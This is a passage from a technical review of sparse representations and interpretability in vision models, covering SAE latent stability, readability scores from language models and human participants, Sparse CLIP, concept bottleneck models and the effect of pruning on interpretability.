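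Some unstable latents are probably noise, though. In examples that Choi and colleagues chose, inconsistent TopK latents and their closest matches in other runs responded to unrelated images, which neither rotation nor finer division explains.

Stability across runs doesn't prove that features are real either. A dictionary of fixed random directions would be perfectly stable if every run used the same ones. Training also favours absorption in every run, so a bird latent that doesn't activate on flamingos could reappear each time. Redundant latents can also raise the stability score. Without the penalty on similar latents, ConSDL's direction score for CLIP was 0.85 rather than 0.78, but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates.

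The best argument for using stability comes from the artificial data, where Choi and colleagues knew the true directions and activations. Across methods and settings, agreement between runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions and 0.99 with recovery of the true activations. However, these data were built as sparse sums of directions, and a real vision model's activations may not have that structure. In research on a single latent, it is sensible to require that the latent reappear with another seed. If it doesn't, the concept may still be in the model, but that latent is poor evidence for it.

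### Readability without human judges

A real feature is of limited use if nobody can tell what it is. Checking thousands of latents by hand takes too long, so Chiaburu and colleagues had a language model explain each latent from image captions and then predict its activity. LLaVA wrote one caption for each cell of a 4 by 4 grid over the image. The language model based its explanation on five of the ten images that activate the latent most, then predicted the latent's activity for the other five and for five random images.

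They applied this to three types of SAE, three vision models (DINOv2, a supervised vision transformer and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP) and three image collections. Each row of the table covers nine of the 27 combinations:

| SAE type | Share of latents active | R² | Readability score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.08 |
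| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.35 |

R² is nearly the same in all three rows, but the readability scores differ by a factor of four. Readability doesn't simply rise with sparsity, because the TopK SAEs were sparser than the ReLU SAEs and scored far worse. But the first two rows have thousands of latents active per patch, so they don't represent sparse codes as most researchers use them. The matching-pursuit row is the fairest test, and it has the highest scores.

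A score of 0.35 is also well above chance. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the cells, one setup's score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score reflects a link between what a cell shows and what the latent does. For comparison, they cite scores of about 0.15 for a similar test on a language model and about 0.66 for one on proteins. The scores depend so much on the captions and the language model that they are safer for comparing SAEs than for judging whether latents are readable.

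Few of the usual quality measures were strongly correlated with each other. One exception was that sparser SAEs had dictionaries whose directions were less perpendicular to each other, contrary to the linear representation hypothesis. But the 27 combinations include only three types of SAE, so this correlation may mostly reflect differences between the types.

Readability didn't correlate strongly with MS, although both should capture whether a latent has a clear meaning. ReLU ranked first on MS and matching pursuit last in all nine pairings of vision model and image collection, but matching pursuit ranked first on readability in six of them. The printed formula for MS could explain this. It omits the division by the total weight, so a latent that is active on few images gets a low score however similar those images are, and the densest code will tend to come first. Chiaburu and colleagues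 report MS values as low as 0.0004, which would fit this explanation. If it is right, we can learn little about the latents from the disagreement.

To check their score against people, they had 16 participants explain two latents and then predict where these would be active. Six of the 20 test images showed no activity, so the comparison used the other 14. On these, the scores of the language model and the participants correlated at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be very weak or very strong. Both latents came from a matching-pursuit SAE and were easy to explain, one being for branches and the other for water. The language model outscored the participants on both, at 0.66 to 0.51 for branches and 0.88 to 0.63 for water. This gives some support to high scores, but it doesn't show whether people would also fail on the many latents with low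 scores.

### Asking people to point and to name

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) report the largest test with people in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They trained TopK SAEs, with 38 active latents per patch, on the last layer of six vision transformers: two supervised models, trained to predict labels, plus DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. For each of 559 photographs from different categories, they selected the three latents that mattered most to a classifier's prediction, so the results concern influential latents rather than a random sample.

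Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate a latent, heat maps showing where it is active in them, and an image generated to activate it as much as possible. They then did one of two tasks. In the first, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the latent to be active. A click scores 50 if the activity there equals the image's average and 100 if it equals the maximum. Between these, the score depends on how the activity ranks among the image's pixels. For example, if the average is higher than the activity at 70% of the pixels, a click on a spot with higher activity than 85% of them scores 75, because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100.

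In the second task, participants described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored each description for *plausibility*, its similarity in CLIP's embedding space to the parts of the nine photographs where the latent was most active, and for *agreement*, its similarity to other people's descriptions of the same latent. About 13,400 answers from 377 people passed the quality checks.

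| Model | Locating (chance: 50) | Plausibility (chance: 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, Base size | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People did well above chance on every model, which is the most direct evidence so far that many vision latents are readable. They found the latents of the supervised Base-size model easier to locate and name than those of the four newer models of the same size. Better performance doesn't seem to explain this difference, since Colin and colleagues found no correlation between readability and accuracy on any task they examined. Models were more readable if their latents were active in small, well-defined areas and if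 their embeddings followed the broad categories that people use. DINOv3's training explicitly promotes local features, and its latents were much easier to locate than DINOv2's. With only six models, though, such correlations can't be very firm.

The choice of latents may also have favoured the supervised models. Latents were chosen for their importance in classifying ImageNet photographs, and supervised models are trained to classify images. Latents that DINOv2 uses for depth or scene layout would rarely be chosen.

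Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the latents of DINOv2, which they located least accurately and agreed on least. Many published descriptions of vision latents come from researchers who looked at the images that activate a latent most strongly and wrote down what they saw, and *Into the Rabbit Hull* did this for DINOv2. Such a label can seem obvious and still fail to predict where the latent will be active in another image.

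None of this shows that people can read latents more easily than the dense units they replace. Colin and colleagues tested only SAE latents in their main study, and so did Chiaburu and colleagues. Pach and colleagues included dense units and latents from the same layer of CLIP, but their participants judged which images looked more alike and didn't name or locate anything. They also grouped the published answers by difference in MS and didn't report how often people preferred a latent to a dense unit. The benchmark that Pach and colleagues planned to release identifies both units in every pair, which should make this easy to count.

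A fair comparison of naming and locating would need new data and a careful method. In older studies of dense units, participants saw examples that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then chose which of two other images activates it. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another. Evidently, they could rule out the wrong image without understanding the unit. The clicking task has no wrong image to rule out, and researchers could also use it on dense units.

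## Can a model be trained to be sparse without losing anything?

Sparse CLIP, which Qin and colleagues trained to be sparse from the start, lost only a little accuracy, although many researchers expect sparsity during training to reduce it. The model classifies images about as well as a dense CLIP of the same size, but it is worse at matching whole scenes with their captions.

### Two changes to CLIP's training

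During training, CLIP turns each image $i$ in a large batch into a vector $u_i$ and each caption $j$ into a vector $v_j$. It compares every image with every caption and converts the cosine similarities into probabilities:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha \cos(u_i, v_j)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\alpha \cos(u_i, v_k)\big)}.$$

Contrastive training raises $p_{ii}$, the probability of matching image $i$ to its own caption, and also the probability of matching each caption to its own image. CLIP learns the factor $\alpha$, called the logit scale, along with its weights, up to a fixed cap.

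CLIP's image and text networks end in a linear projection, which in the ViT-L/14 model outputs 768 numbers. Qin and colleagues widen this output 72-fold, to 55,296 dimensions, and apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They keep CLIP's loss and add no decoder or penalty on active dimensions.

They first tried the recipe on a smaller model, ViT-B/32, with 15 million image-caption pairs. Adding a ReLU at the original width of 512 lowered accuracy. Widening the embedding raised accuracy, but only with the ReLU. As the ReLU embedding grew, the number of active dimensions levelled off, so a smaller share was active. Without the ReLU, every dimension stayed active at any width.

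An L1 penalty and a TopK rule with $K = 512$ both did worse than the plain ReLU on ImageNet. Both cut the number of active dimensions sharply from the first steps of training, whereas the ReLU reduces it gradually. Qin and colleagues think that early sparsity restricts what the model can learn. The accuracies fit this explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of timing. A TopK run that starts with a large $K$ and lowers it slowly would isolate that effect.

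Lowering the cap on the logit scale left fewer dimensions active, and at a cap of 20 accuracy fell substantially. Qin and colleagues have no complete explanation for why a lower cap increases sparsity, but the formula suggests one. At a scale of 100, a caption whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as probable. At a scale of 40, it is only $e^{4} \approx 55$ times as probable, and reaching the same ratio of 22,000 takes a difference of 0.25. A low cap therefore pushes the similarity of mismatched pairs towards zero, and two non-negative vectors have a similarity of exactly zero only if they share no active dimension.

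### Why the ReLU gives the axes a meaning

In an ordinary embedding, positive and negative terms in a dot product can cancel, so the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular even though all four numbers are nonzero. After a ReLU, no values are negative and the terms can't cancel, so unrelated inputs have to use different dimensions to be perpendicular.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, worked out the theory behind this, mainly for training on images alone, where a matching pair consists of two altered versions of one photograph. Let the table $A$ record how often any two altered images form a matching pair, suitably normalised, and let $F$ contain one embedding per row, scaled by how common the image is. For one version of the contrastive loss, training amounts to minimising

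$$\lVert A - F F^{\top} \rVert^2 .$$

The embeddings factorise the table. If $F$ cannot contain negative numbers, the factorisation becomes non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique known for splitting pictures of faces into recognisable parts. For CLIP, the rows of the table are images and the columns are captions, and the product is $F_V F_L^{\top}$, where $F_V$ contains the image embeddings and $F_L$ the caption embeddings.

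Without the constraint, the axes are as arbitrary as those inside a transformer, because rotating all the embeddings together leaves every dot product the same. The constraint rules out most rotations. For example, turning $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, and the second vector breaks the constraint. Swapping the two axes is still allowed, but it only changes their order.

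Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution is unique, apart from the order and scale of the dimensions, if the images come from hidden classes and every class has at least one image that belongs to it alone. If skis never appeared without snow, they would violate this condition, so the proof doesn't rule out merging such concepts. The proof also applies to a different loss from CLIP's. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect readable axes in Sparse CLIP but doesn't guarantee them. One could test whether the theory holds there by training Sparse CLIP twice with different seeds and matching the dimensions, as other researchers have done with SAEs.

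In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 90% of the values in any one image's non-negative embedding were zero. On 100 ImageNet classes, a linear classifier reached 68.9% accuracy on the non-negative embeddings and 66.8% on ordinary ones. Keeping only the 512 dimensions with the highest average activation, out of 2,048, did not reduce accuracy, while keeping 512 random ones lowered it to 64.3%. In one model, however, 86 of 512 dimensions were never active, so some capacity was wasted.

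### Better on single objects, worse on whole scenes

For the full-size experiment, Qin and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs, going through them about six times. They made two sparse models, with caps of 50 ("Sparse") and 40 ("Sparse+"), and compared them with a dense baseline:

| | Dense | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
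| Zero-shot accuracy, average of ImageNet and five related sets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult) | 67.8 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| Average of six fine-grained sets | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Aircraft models | 50.8 | 53.7 | 48.5 |
| Naming the object in a given box | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
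| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

The half-point gain in average accuracy comes from one test, ImageNet-A, where Sparse is 4.1 points better than the dense model. Without that test, its average would be about 0.2 points lower than the dense model's. Aircraft likewise account for most of the gain on fine-grained classes, and there Sparse+ falls below the dense model. It is fair to call the classification results about equal, but not an improvement.

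It's also unclear how much the sparsity contributes to the gains. The wide projection adds 14% more parameters to the image network, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether these explain the improvement. In their small-scale runs, width without a ReLU brought no improvement, but this doesn't settle the question. Without a ReLU, the two projections are combined in a dot product and act much like a single matrix, so extra width hardly expands what the model can express. A better control would be a dense CLIP with 14% more parameters in its other layers.

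The loss in retrieval is more consistent: it appears in both directions and grows with sparsity. Qin and colleagues suggest that few active dimensions and a low cap make the model concentrate on the main subject of an image. This would hurt retrieval on COCO, whose captions usually mention several things, but help when the image is already cropped to one object. The two trends in the table fit this explanation. But retrieval also requires telling apart many similar scenes, and a low cap could make it harder to detect fine differences even between pictures of a single object.

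COCO's object labels would allow a direct test of whether the sparse model underrepresents secondary subjects. If it does, its disadvantage should grow with the number of objects in the image and nearly vanish for images with one. Linear probes for small objects should also do worse on the sparse embedding than on the dense one, while probes for the largest object should do equally well on both. Training a dense CLIP with a cap of 40 or 50 would help separate the effect of sparsity from that of the cap. If this model lost as much in retrieval as the sparse one, sparsity would not be the cause of the loss.

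Qin and colleagues also connected each of the three image networks to a language model and tested the combination on four sets of questions about images. Each sparse network scored higher than the dense one on some sets and lower on others. On questions about diagrams, for example, the dense network scored 67.2, Sparse 66.4 and Sparse+ 70.6.

### Clarity, and what it is compared with

Sparse CLIP has no reconstruction to score, so Qin and colleagues measured readability with Clarity, a score that needs only the images that activate each feature (here, each dimension of the embedding). Let $\mathcal{I}_i$ be the set of images on which feature $i$ exceeds a small threshold, and let $e(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$ in a separate judging model. Then

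$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_i|(|\mathcal{I}_i| - 1)} \sum_{\substack{x, x' \in \mathcal{I}_i \\ x \neq x'}} \cos\big(e(x), e(x')\big),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ contains all features that activate on at least two images. For each feature, one averages the similarity of all pairs of its images, and then one averages over features.

| | Clarity on ImageNet | Clarity on web images | Active per ImageNet image |
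|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset baseline | 0.485 | 0.422 | – |
| Prisma SAE, layer 11 | 0.519 | 0.509 | 916 |
| SAE by Daujotas | 0.521 | 0.450 | over 10,000 |
| Sparse | 0.549 | 0.542 | 469 |
| Sparse+ | 0.559 | 0.557 | 344 |

Both sparse models score higher than both SAEs, but the differences are small on this scale. The dataset baseline, presumably the average similarity of any two images, is 0.485 on ImageNet. The Prisma SAE scores 0.034 above that baseline, and Sparse+ scores 0.074 above it.

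Clarity also ignores how strongly an image activates a feature. Suppose a feature is strongly active on ten photographs of dogs and barely active on ten of ships, with similarities of 0.8 within each group and 0.4 between them. Its score is 0.59, though the dog photographs alone would score 0.8. So Clarity, like the MonoSemanticity score, disadvantages features that activate on many images. The Prisma latents that Qin and colleagues counted were active on about 4% of ImageNet images on average, and the features of Sparse+ on about 0.7%. Part of the gap may reflect this difference in density.

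The features are scored with OpenAI's original CLIP, a dense model trained to match images with text. Features score higher when their images would have similar captions, and may score low when their images share only a texture or a camera angle. This probably favors Sparse CLIP, whose features come from the layer that CLIP compares with text, over an SAE on an earlier layer. The Prisma SAE also comes from a smaller model with coarser patches and was trained only on ImageNet images, while Sparse CLIP was trained on billions of web images.

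All these differences would disappear if Qin and colleagues trained an SAE with 55,296 latents, about 344 of them active, on the final embedding of their own dense baseline. Until someone makes this comparison, the scores show only that Sparse CLIP is more coherent than two particular SAEs, not that training for sparsity is better than recoding.

Even Sparse+ has hundreds of active features per image. That is a tiny fraction of the 55,296 features, but a long list to read as a description of one photograph. Klotz and colleagues found that their SAEs matched bird attributes best with 16 or 32 active latents.

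### Features shared by images and text

SAEs trained on ordinary CLIP embeddings mostly produced latents that were active only for images or only for text. When Qin and colleagues repeated this measurement on Sparse+, most features were active for both.

Sparse CLIP's training makes it almost inevitable that an image and its caption share active dimensions. Because the vectors are non-negative, the similarity of the pair is a sum of products, one for each dimension active in both. If they shared none, their similarity would be zero, the lowest possible value. An SAE's objective doesn't require shared dimensions. This sharing is therefore a real advantage of Sparse CLIP, but we learn nothing new from it about how a dense CLIP connects images with text.

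Shared features can be named without captions or human labels. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 English words through the text network and noted which words activated each feature most. They report that the words matched the images for most features. A "dog" feature responded to photographs, abstract logos and the written word. A "British" feature responded to pictures of currency, buildings and food, and to the names of cities.

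The method can also give a feature the wrong name. For one feature the top word was "conjunctivitis", but some of its images showed eye make-up. Qin and colleagues suggest that the model confuses the two. Someone who saw only the word would not expect the feature to activate on a cosmetics advertisement. It isn't known how often this happens, but researchers could find out by asking people to predict a feature's activity from its name.

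Most features were already active for both images and text after 1% of training, but their meanings could still change. One feature responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham.

Qin and colleagues also edited features in the language model that uses Sparse+ as its vision encoder. For each of 50,000 ImageNet images, they switched off the features most associated with the correct label, raised those of a random other label, and asked the model to name the main subject. Its answers moved away from the correct label and towards the other one. Changing one or two features worked best, while raising many features strongly often made the model give abnormally long, broken answers.

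### A sparse model explains itself

For any image and caption, one can list exactly how much each feature adds to Sparse CLIP's similarity score. This isn't possible with an SAE on a dense CLIP, because the SAE's reconstruction error also affects the score. But the list covers only the last step of the computation. The transformer layers before the projection are not sparse, and the list doesn't explain why a feature such as "dog" became active.

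The list also doesn't explain the dense model. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't transfer directly to existing dense CLIP models. Suppose Sparse CLIP recognises a husky by its face, and the dense model by the snow around it. Both might label nearly all the test images correctly, yet even a perfect account of Sparse CLIP would misdescribe the dense model. A company that has already deployed a dense CLIP and wants to know why it fails can't find out by training a different model. It could switch to Sparse CLIP, which is a good reason to develop such models, but the new model may make different mistakes.

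Showing that the two learned the same concepts would take several kinds of evidence:

- Their answers should agree image by image, including the wrong ones, about as often as those of two dense CLIPs trained with different seeds.
- For each sparse feature, a linear probe on the dense embedding should predict its activity on new images. The reverse should hold for latents from an SAE on the dense model, since otherwise the dense model may have concepts that Sparse CLIP lacks.
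- Changing one attribute in a photograph, such as a bird's breast pattern, should affect matching features in both models.
- Moving the dense embedding along the direction of a matched feature should change the dense model's answers as the same edit does in Sparse CLIP.

The edits are needed as well as the probes. In the husky example, both embeddings might contain the face and the snow, and only the edits would show that the two models use them differently.

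### Classifiers restricted to named concepts

Unlike Sparse CLIP, whose features get their names after training, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) starts with named concepts. Each unit in one of its layers stands for a chosen concept, such as "a red head", and a linear classifier takes only that layer as input. The layer can be dense, but researchers often make the classifier sparse so that each class depends on a few concepts.

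An influential early version is that of Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the typical features of each class and removed duplicates and concepts too close to a class name. They then trained a layer on top of an existing vision model so that each unit's activity followed CLIP's score for its concept. Finally, they trained a classifier with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. For ImageNet, the layer had 4,505 concepts. Their accuracies separate the cost of the concepts from the cost of sparsity:

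| | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original features, dense classifier | 76.13 | 48.56 |
| Concept layer, dense classifier | 74.09 | 48.25 |
| Concept layer, sparse classifier | 71.95 | 43.68 |
| Original features, sparse classifier | 74.35 | 38.46 |

On ImageNet, the concept layer and the sparsity each lowered accuracy by about two points. On Places365, sparsity caused nearly all of the 4.9-point loss. The last row shows that a sparse classifier loses less accuracy if its inputs suit the task. The vision model was trained on ImageNet, so its own features worked well there but poorly on the scenes in Places365, where concepts tailored to the task did better.

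But people could follow the sparse classifier's decisions. When the dense classifier labeled an image a miniature poodle, its ten most important concepts explained almost none of the decision. Oikarinen and colleagues could find faulty weights in the sparse classifier and correct them by hand. Changing ten weights fixed 38 predictions and made 17 others wrong.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) leave CLIP unchanged and make the concept scores sparse instead of the classifier. They train an SAE on CLIP's image embeddings, let language models name the latents and discard unsuitable ones, and select concepts that together reconstruct the embeddings well. Each image then becomes a sparse combination of CLIP's text vectors for these concepts, and a linear classifier uses only that combination. Accuracy averaged 86.97% over eleven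 datasets, against 87.38% for a linear classifier on the dense embedding. On ImageNet, the concept-based classifier scored higher, at 84.48% against 83.90%. The largest losses were 1.8 points on skin tumours and 1.7 on satellite images. Gong and colleagues note that general-purpose language models may struggle to describe skin tumours precisely.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *AnyBottle* (2026) matched the accuracy of a black-box model on most of six datasets with a small selected set of concepts, and came within two points of it on dog breeds and skin lesions. On three of the datasets, 27 or fewer concepts gave 90% of the accuracy that the full set gave. In *CI-CBM* (2026), which adds new classes over time, a sparse classifier did slightly better than a dense one, possibly because the dense one relied too much on artificial stand-ins for the older classes. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026),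 however, accuracy fell steadily as the number of usable concepts shrank, both for ordinary CBMs and for a new type that decides in stages. How much accuracy a model loses by being sparse evidently depends on how many classes there are, how similar they are, and how few concepts it can use.

### High accuracy with the wrong concepts

A concept bottleneck model can be accurate even if its concepts mean nothing. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Srivastava and colleagues in which a dense classifier on an untrained, random concept layer matched the black-box model. This happens once the layer has about as many units as the vision model has features, because a random mixture of that size loses no information and the classifier can undo it. Sparsity weakens the effect, since undoing the mixture takes many weights.

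Gong and colleagues' results need a similar check. Any 768 independent directions can rebuild an embedding of 768 numbers exactly, whatever their names, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the names are right unless very few directions are active at a time. In one example, a Tibetan terrier was classified correctly, but the most important concept was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". In a study, 39 volunteers still rated Gong and colleagues' explanations higher than concepts that a language model had listed without seeing the images.

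Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, measured how often the active concepts are right. They used the CUB bird photographs and defined precision as the share of a model's active concepts that the annotators had also marked. (Their Clarity score is the harmonic mean of sparsity, precision and accuracy, and has nothing to do with the score of the same name used for Sparse CLIP.)

| Model | Accuracy, % | Concepts inactive, % | Precision |
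|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 61.7 | 93.6 | 0.65 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5 | 83.2 | 0.11 |
| Label-Free CBM | 70.1 | 96.2 | 0.17 |
| CLIP scores, learned selection | 76.4 | 95.6 | 0.18 |
| Trained attribute predictor, learned selection | 77.5 | 96.6 | 0.54 |

Each photograph has about 32 of the 312 attributes, so picking attributes at random would give a precision of about 0.10. Post-hoc CBM does only slightly better. The model with CLIP scores is accurate and sparse, but of the 14 or so active concepts that explain its prediction for each image, only two or three are correct. It has learned to identify species from certain combinations of wrong attributes.

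The test puts Label-Free CBM at a disadvantage because Panousis and Marcos replaced its large generated vocabulary with the 312 attributes. CLIP is also close to guessing on many of these attributes, so the poor results are partly due to the scores the models receive. The last two rows support this. Both models select concepts in the same way and have nearly the same accuracy and sparsity, but the one whose attribute predictor learned from human annotations has three times the precision.

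Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images and asked whether the model had classified each image correctly. Average trust in a model correlated at 0.94 with its precision and −0.47 with its accuracy. The reported p-values correspond to only eight models, so the negative correlation could easily be chance. Still, people who saw only the concepts had no evident way to tell which models were usually right.

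## Does removing weights make a vision model easier to interpret?

Pruning is the easiest way to get a sparse vision model, and it often reduces accuracy only slightly. A small loss of accuracy does not mean that the deleted weights were clutter or that the pruned model will be easier to understand.

### Three hypotheses

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, distinguish three ways in which pruning could affect interpretability:

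- *No relationship.* Interpretability stays the same until pruning removes so many weights that accuracy falls.
- *Improvement.* Unnecessary weights obscure a simpler function, and removing them exposes it.
- *Harm.* A large network has room to represent many recognisable concepts separately. With fewer weights, it has to compress them into forms that people can't recognise.

A more recent version of the second hypothesis builds on superposition. If the directions of features overlap, the weights also connect unrelated features. Researchers writing in Transformer Circuits Thread call these connections interference weights. They are useless or harmful to the model but look as if they had a function. If they can be identified, removing them might leave a sparse network whose remaining weights show how it really works. The usual pruning methods instead remove weights that seem to contribute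 little to a layer's output, which may not be the interference weights.

### Counting the units that match a concept

Frankle and Bau used magnitude pruning, which sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. They applied it to ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image, and each filter is one unit. In each round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights, which left about 17% of the original weights after eight rounds and 11% after ten. They then reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again from there, so it could learn new features instead of just repairing old ones. The pruned network also kept all its units, so it could in principle have as many interpretable units as before.

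To count the interpretable units, they used a method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had developed. It needs a large set of images in which people have labelled over a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, it finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the images. It then enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marks the region $M$ above that level. If $L$ is the region labelled with a concept, the overlap between the unit and the concept is

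$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|},$$

where both sums run over the images. Frankle and Bau call a unit interpretable if its overlap with some concept is above 0.05. The original method used 0.04.

This standard is lenient. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels and dogs cover 300. If 20 of the unit's pixels fall on dogs, the overlap is 20/380, or about 0.053, and the unit counts as a dog detector, although 80% of its active pixels are elsewhere. The threshold can't be much higher, because a unit's active region is so small. If an object covers 5% of all pixels, even a unit that is active only on that object can't have an overlap above 0.1.

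The labels agree reasonably well with human judgement in late layers. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older network, raters accepted 71% of the labels that the method gave to interpretable units, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the method's labels.

Bau and colleagues showed that a network's interpretability can change without its accuracy changing. When they randomly rotated the 256 axes of an AlexNet layer, the number of distinct concepts matched by a unit fell by 80%. The rotation needn't affect accuracy, because later layers can undo it. The first hypothesis is not trivial, because pruning could likewise have made the units of ResNet-50 harder to interpret without reducing its accuracy.

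Removing weights did not make the networks that Frankle and Bau studied easier to interpret. They examined the last group of layers, which has 2,048 units, in three networks trained from different starting weights. The number of interpretable units, the number of distinct concepts and accuracy all held steady until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined together. These results support the first hypothesis.

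Many individual units changed even though the totals stayed steady. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. So only about 56% of the original concept units kept their concept, and labels written for the dense network would no longer fit the rest. Pruning may not be the main cause, because each round also retrained the network almost from the beginning. Retraining the dense network from the same early point would show how many units change their concept without any pruning, but Frankle and Bau didn't report this comparison.

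They also broke the concepts down by type for one of the three networks. Scenes and objects fluctuated more than simpler concepts and were more likely to disappear under extreme pruning. That would make sense if high-level concepts depend on long chains of weights, but the result comes from a single run.

Concept units also seem to matter for a network's decisions, which is a reason to count them. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) switched off units in a network that recognises scenes. For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When the researchers removed the 20 units most important to a class, out of 512 in the layer, accuracy on that class fell to 53% on average, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. A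 pruned network that keeps its concept units therefore probably keeps something its decisions depend on, although it could still combine those units differently.

### A score that a broken network can pass

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, studied GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. They removed individual weights, whole filters, or the input connections of filters, and scored the results with the Mechanistic Interpretability Score (MIS). This score automates the older test with strongly and weakly activating images, and software judges the similarity of the images in place of people.

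Von Rad and Seuffert found no significant correlation (0.092) between the share of weights removed and the MIS, which agrees with Frankle and Bau. But networks also had high MIS scores when they had lost so many weights, without any retraining, that their accuracy was about 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that a network can be easy to interpret and still classify badly. For example, if a network only distinguished colours, its accuracy would be poor, but an observer could easily predict which images activate its units.

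A score that is high for a broken network is of little use for judging whether pruning has made a working network's decisions easier to understand. Scores were also consistently low in the last layer, even though each unit there stands for one class and should be easy to interpret. In the three pruned networks tested, these last-layer scores were unrelated to how well the network recognised the corresponding class.

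Their accuracy results show that retraining can make pruning look more beneficial than it is. The best pruned network, with 60% of its weights removed, reached 72.3%, more than the original GoogLeNet, but it had also trained for 50 more epochs (passes through the training data). After 50 more epochs, the dense network reached 72.1%, so extra training accounts for nearly all of the apparent benefit of pruning. Extra training could also distort comparisons of interpretability.

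### Five levels and a finetuned control

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) applies this control to interpretability in vision transformers. The study, called IMPACT, mainly concerns DeiT-III, a supervised, 12-layer model of the Base size, and repeats the main comparisons on the older DeiT-B.

Most of its pruned models come from Wanda, a method that Sun and colleagues designed for language models. Magnitude pruning looks only at the weight, but a small weight can matter if its input is large. Wanda therefore scores the weight $W_{ij}$ from input $j$ to output $i$ as

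$$|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over a set of calibration images, one for each of the 1,000 classes. For example, a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 10 scores 1, and a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores 0.5. Magnitude pruning would remove the first before the second, and Wanda the reverse. Wanda ranks the weights of each output separately, so all outputs lose the same share of their connections.

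Zhang pruned models to 70% or 90% sparsity, then trained each for two more epochs to recover accuracy. Some models learned from the correct labels and others by distillation, in which the pruned model learns to imitate the dense model's predictions. The dense control got the same training on labels but no pruning. This finetuning alone lowered the dense model's accuracy from 83.7% to 81.6% and raised its average confidence in its predictions from 0.78 to 0.89. The model pruned to 70% reached 80.4%, so pruning accounts for only 1.2 of the 3.3 points it lost. At 90% sparsity, accuracy was 61.5%.

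In distillation, the original model serves as the control, because a dense copy trained to imitate it would match it perfectly from the start and have practically nothing to learn.

IMPACT compares the models at five levels:

| Level | Measure | Easier to interpret if | Dense | Dense, finetuned | Pruned to 70% | Pruned to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Modularity gap | higher | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
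| Neurons | Discriminability | higher | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Neurons | Label entropy | lower | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.80 |
| SAE features | Discriminability | higher | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Class circuits | Size, % of nodes | lower | 15.0 | 0.24 points above dense | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Attribution maps | Deletion gain over random | higher | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Attribution maps | Insertion, relative to confidence | higher | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.766 | 0.577 |

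The pruned models in the table come from Wanda and finetuning on labels. Only the weights look simpler than in the dense model.

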